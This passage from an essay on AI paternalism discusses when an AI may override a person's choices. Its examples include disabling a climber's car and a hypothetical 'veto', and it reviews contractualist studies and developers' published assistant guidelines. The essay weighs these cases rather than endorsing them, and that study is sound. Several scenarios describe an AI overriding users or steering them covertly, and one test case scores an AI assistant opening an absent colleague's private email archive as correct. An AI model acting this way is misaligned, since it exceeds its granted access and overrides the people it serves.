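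The climber's case shows how much depends on that number. She is the only person with anything at stake, so the product contains only her own gain. Suppose the AI leaves her alone if there is no agreement. Measured by her preferences, going might be worth 10 and staying 6, so she loses 4 if the AI stops her. Measured by her welfare, an almost certainly fatal climb might be worth 2 and staying at home 50, so she gains 48 if it stops her. Levine and colleagues allow either measure. The formula therefore can't settle whether the AI should stop her until someone decides whether to count her preferences or her welfare, which is most of what people disagree about when they debate paternalism.

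The assumptions used in simulated bargaining create a further difficulty. In their experiment, Levine and colleagues told language models to imagine bargainers with perfect information and to assume that the decision need not set a precedent. A simulated climber with perfect information might agree to stay at home even though the real one has heard the forecast and refused. And if each decision stands alone, the bargainers have no reason to discuss what it would be like to live under a rule, which is the consideration that leads Scanlon to think Grey may keep his organ.

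Stored rules restore some of this security, but the theory justifies them mainly as approximations that save computing effort. A superintelligence could simulate a negotiation with almost no effort. As that effort approaches zero, the formula requires the system to work out every case afresh, so it would follow a rule only when the rule happened to give the best answer. People then couldn't predict what it would do. To avoid this, the formula would have to include predictability as a benefit to the people who live under the rule.

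*The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* (2026), a commentary on the psychological theory behind the proposal, argues that computational capacity alone doesn't determine which moral process people use.

### Do people reason this way?

The proposal draws on experiments about when people think it is acceptable to break a rule. In *When rules are over-ruled*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) told 360 online participants about a man called Hank. A rich stranger offers Hank money to do something to his absent neighbour's property, such as painting the mailbox blue or demolishing the house. Each participant judged ten kinds of damage for the same offer, which ranged from $100 to $1 million between participants. For some participants, the stranger instead threatened to kill Hank's son. Another 100 people estimated how much compensation an owner would want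 for each kind of damage.

If people imagine a bargain with the neighbour, they should find the damage more acceptable when Hank has plenty of money to share and when the neighbour would want little of it. Both effects appeared, but nearly 60% of participants judged every case they saw unacceptable, which suggests that those participants were simply applying a rule about other people's property.

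A second study tested whether participants wanted only to do as much good as possible with the money. Hank now picks a stranger, Steve, from the phone book and can earn $1 million by painting Steve's house. He has also read about Carol, whose house someone repainted by accident. Of 163 participants, 42% said Hank should accept and give some of the money to Steve alone, and another 42% said he should refuse. Only 2% wanted him to give the money to charity, and nobody wanted him to pay Carol alone. Participants seem to have thought that Hank owed Steve something because he needed Steve's agreement.

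The third pair of studies, with 727 participants, comes closest to paternalism. Some participants read that the neighbour was reasonable and would probably agree to the painting if it left him better off. Others read that he was very protective of his house and would probably refuse even if he thought it would leave him better off. The second group was less likely to want Hank to paint the house and share the money, so the neighbour's expected refusal affected their judgement even though the deal would have benefited him.

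This result is a reason for caution about using simulated agreement to override a real refusal. It also differs from Scanlon's test, in which objections rest on generic reasons and an unusually stubborn neighbour gets no special treatment. But Hank profits too, so the neighbour's case isn't purely paternalistic. Someone might think Hank should leave the house alone but should stop the neighbour from falling off the roof.

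*The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2020) illustrates a different method, universalisation, with a lake where 20 holidaymakers fish. A new type of hook catches many more fish. If fewer than three people use it, nothing bad happens, but if more than seven do, the fish die out. John wants to use it and knows that nobody else will.

In one version, none of the others would want to use the hook, and 76% of participants said John could use it. In the other, all of them would like to use it but refrain because they worry about the fish, and only 44% said he could. There were 608 participants across both versions and several similar stories. The actual effect of John's choice was the same in both versions, so participants seem to have asked what would happen if everyone felt free to use the hook.

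Participants might also have inferred a social norm against the hook because others refrained from using it. To test this, the researchers gave another 250 people a story in which the others all wanted the hook but kept to traditional fishing out of personal commitment. When too many hooks would destroy the fish, 51% said that John could use one, compared with 93% when no number of hooks would do any damage. The norm was the same in both cases, so it can't explain the difference.

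Not everyone reasons like this. In a later study that varied how many people were interested, 55% of participants always found John's action acceptable and 18% never did. The other 27% changed their judgements, mostly around the point where too many hooks would harm the fish.

Universalisation can reveal a problem that bargaining over one case misses. In a simulated negotiation, the climber might agree to let her car's AI stop her once a year, but if her bank's and her doctor's systems followed the same rule, the stops would add up. A single superintelligence would have to apply this test to its own future decisions, since there might be no other systems to copy it.

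### Can language models follow the method?

Levine and colleagues then tried the approach on four language models: DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. They developed their prompts on 130 stories about Hank and tested them on 240 about AI agents. In the 120 easy stories, breaking a rule would do serious harm for a small gain. In the 120 hard ones, breaking the rule would do minor harm and benefit everyone, including the person the rule protects.

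In one hard scenario, an AI assistant needs an old work email to save a project. The email is in the private archive of a colleague, Chloe, who is away and unreachable. The project would earn the team a $1.2 million bonus and secure everyone's job for two years, including Chloe's. The researchers counted opening the archive as the correct answer.

They prompted each model in four ways: to give only a yes or no, to apply simple rules, to simulate a negotiation, or to choose between rules and negotiation depending on how unusual the case was and how much was at stake. Applying rules took little computing and worked well on easy cases but badly on hard ones. Simulated negotiation was nearly always correct but produced the most text. Models that chose a method came between the two in computing and accuracy, and the smallest model, o4-mini, seemed to gain the most from this prompt.

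These scores show that the models could follow the instructions, but they are weak evidence that the answers were morally right. The researchers decided which answers were correct by asking what would benefit everyone, and in the negotiation prompt they told the models to look for that. A critic who thinks the AI should leave Chloe's archive alone would mark the same answers wrong.

The story also depends on Chloe being unreachable. An AI that has to guess what Chloe would want is in a similar position to one that finds the climber confused by cold on the mountain, where Rule 3 requires it to follow the climber's settled aims. When the climber is at home packing, the AI can ask her, and simulating her consent adds nothing to her answer.

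### Objections that defeat one another

*A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making*, which Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme presented in August 2026, stays closer to Scanlon. It proposes a way for household robots and other agents to compare individual objections using formal argumentation, a branch of logic in which some arguments count as attacks on others and a fixed procedure determines which to accept.

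The system first records how strongly a fact bears on each value for each person. If the strength reaches a set minimum, the fact becomes a moral reason for that person. The system then builds arguments for or against an action, each normally using one person's reason. Settled facts determine who is entitled to which argument. For instance, a person can't object to an action solely because it physically harms someone else.

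Two arguments with opposite conclusions attack each other, and an attack succeeds unless the attacking argument is weaker. A strong argument therefore defeats a weak one, and ten weak arguments have no more effect than one. If two opposing arguments are equally strong, each defeats the other and the system reaches no verdict.

In the paper's only worked example, a home assistant must decide whether to tell a smoker's partner that the smoker has secretly had a cigarette. The smoker's privacy reason has a strength of 3, and the partner's autonomy reason, that the information would help him make better choices, has a strength of 2. The privacy reason is stronger, so the assistant keeps quiet. If the smoker had consented to disclosure, a further rule would have disabled the privacy argument. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues did not test the framework on people or on a working robot.

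When we apply it to the climber, the action is disabling her car. She has one argument for this, based on her survival, and one against it, based on her control over her own life. With invented strengths and a minimum of 2, the results are as follows.

| What the climber cares about | Survival | Control | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coming home matters most | 5 | 3 | Disable the car |
| The mountains matter most | 3 | 5 | Leave the car alone |
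| Both matter equally | 4 | 4 | No verdict |

The framework uses each person's own view of how much a value is at stake, so the devoted climber gets to go. This is more individualised than Scanlon's generic reasons. It also makes the system easy to manipulate, as Marcos-Vidal and colleagues admit, because people can exaggerate their values to win. In a dispute between two people, exaggerating would be unfair to the other person. The climber would cheat nobody by exaggerating how much she wants control, though she might deceive herself. In practice, Marcos-Vidal and colleagues expect that designers would usually set the strength of each value or that the system would infer it from context. Whoever sets the strengths could decide the climber's case by giving survival a strength of 5 for everyone.

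The consent rule can represent Rule 4. If the climber asked last month to be stopped, her request would disable the argument from control. The designers would have to add facts about whether she had since cancelled the request and whether the notice period had ended.

Rule 6 is harder to represent, because the framework evaluates one action at a time and doesn't count cumulative effects. An evaluation of only today's car leaves out the burden of a permanent guard, which was the main argument against a veto. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues list sequences of decisions as a problem for future work. They also say their account of how an argument's strength relates to reasonable rejection is only informal.

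### What AI developers tell their assistants

Anthropic and OpenAI publish documents that describe how their assistants should behave. Both companies revise these documents, so the comparison here uses Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI's December 2025 Model Spec. Such a document can directly shape a model. In Anthropic's method, as Levine and colleagues describe it, a model criticises and revises its own answers using a written constitution, and is then trained on the revised answers.

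Anthropic's constitution says Claude should care about users' long-term wellbeing but also respect their right to make decisions about their own lives, and it describes moralising and paternalism as disrespectful. If someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only herself, Claude should weigh her welfare against her autonomy and generally favour autonomy. An assistant following this would probably warn the climber and then help her plan the route, so it would avoid the kind of refusal that is paternalistic by Shiffrin's definition.

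OpenAI's Model Spec takes a similar position. The assistant may push back when a request conflicts with the user's own long-term goals, but should respect her final decision. If someone is in imminent physical danger, it should offer safety advice but generally not try to intervene in other ways.

Both documents therefore resemble Rule 1, and neither gives the assistant anything like the veto in Rule 6. They also come close to the amended Rule 7. The constitution treats it as a warning sign if Claude influences someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, and the Model Spec forbids steering users towards the assistant's own agenda, including by leaving out relevant facts. But the Model Spec's ban targets hidden agendas, so it is less clear how it applies to an assistant that steers someone only for her own good.

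Neither company derives these rules from Scanlon's test. Anthropic's constitution has some contractualist elements, since it encourages Claude to act in ways that a wide variety of people could reasonably accept, and mentions universalisation and the veil of ignorance as useful ideals. But it offers these as general guidance, not as a way to determine when Claude may override someone.

OpenAI limits intervention on the grounds that current technology can't reliably detect and handle such emergencies, so mistaken interventions would do more harm than good. This is a good reason to limit today's assistants, but, like the similar argument about human officials, it would be much weaker for a reliable superintelligence.
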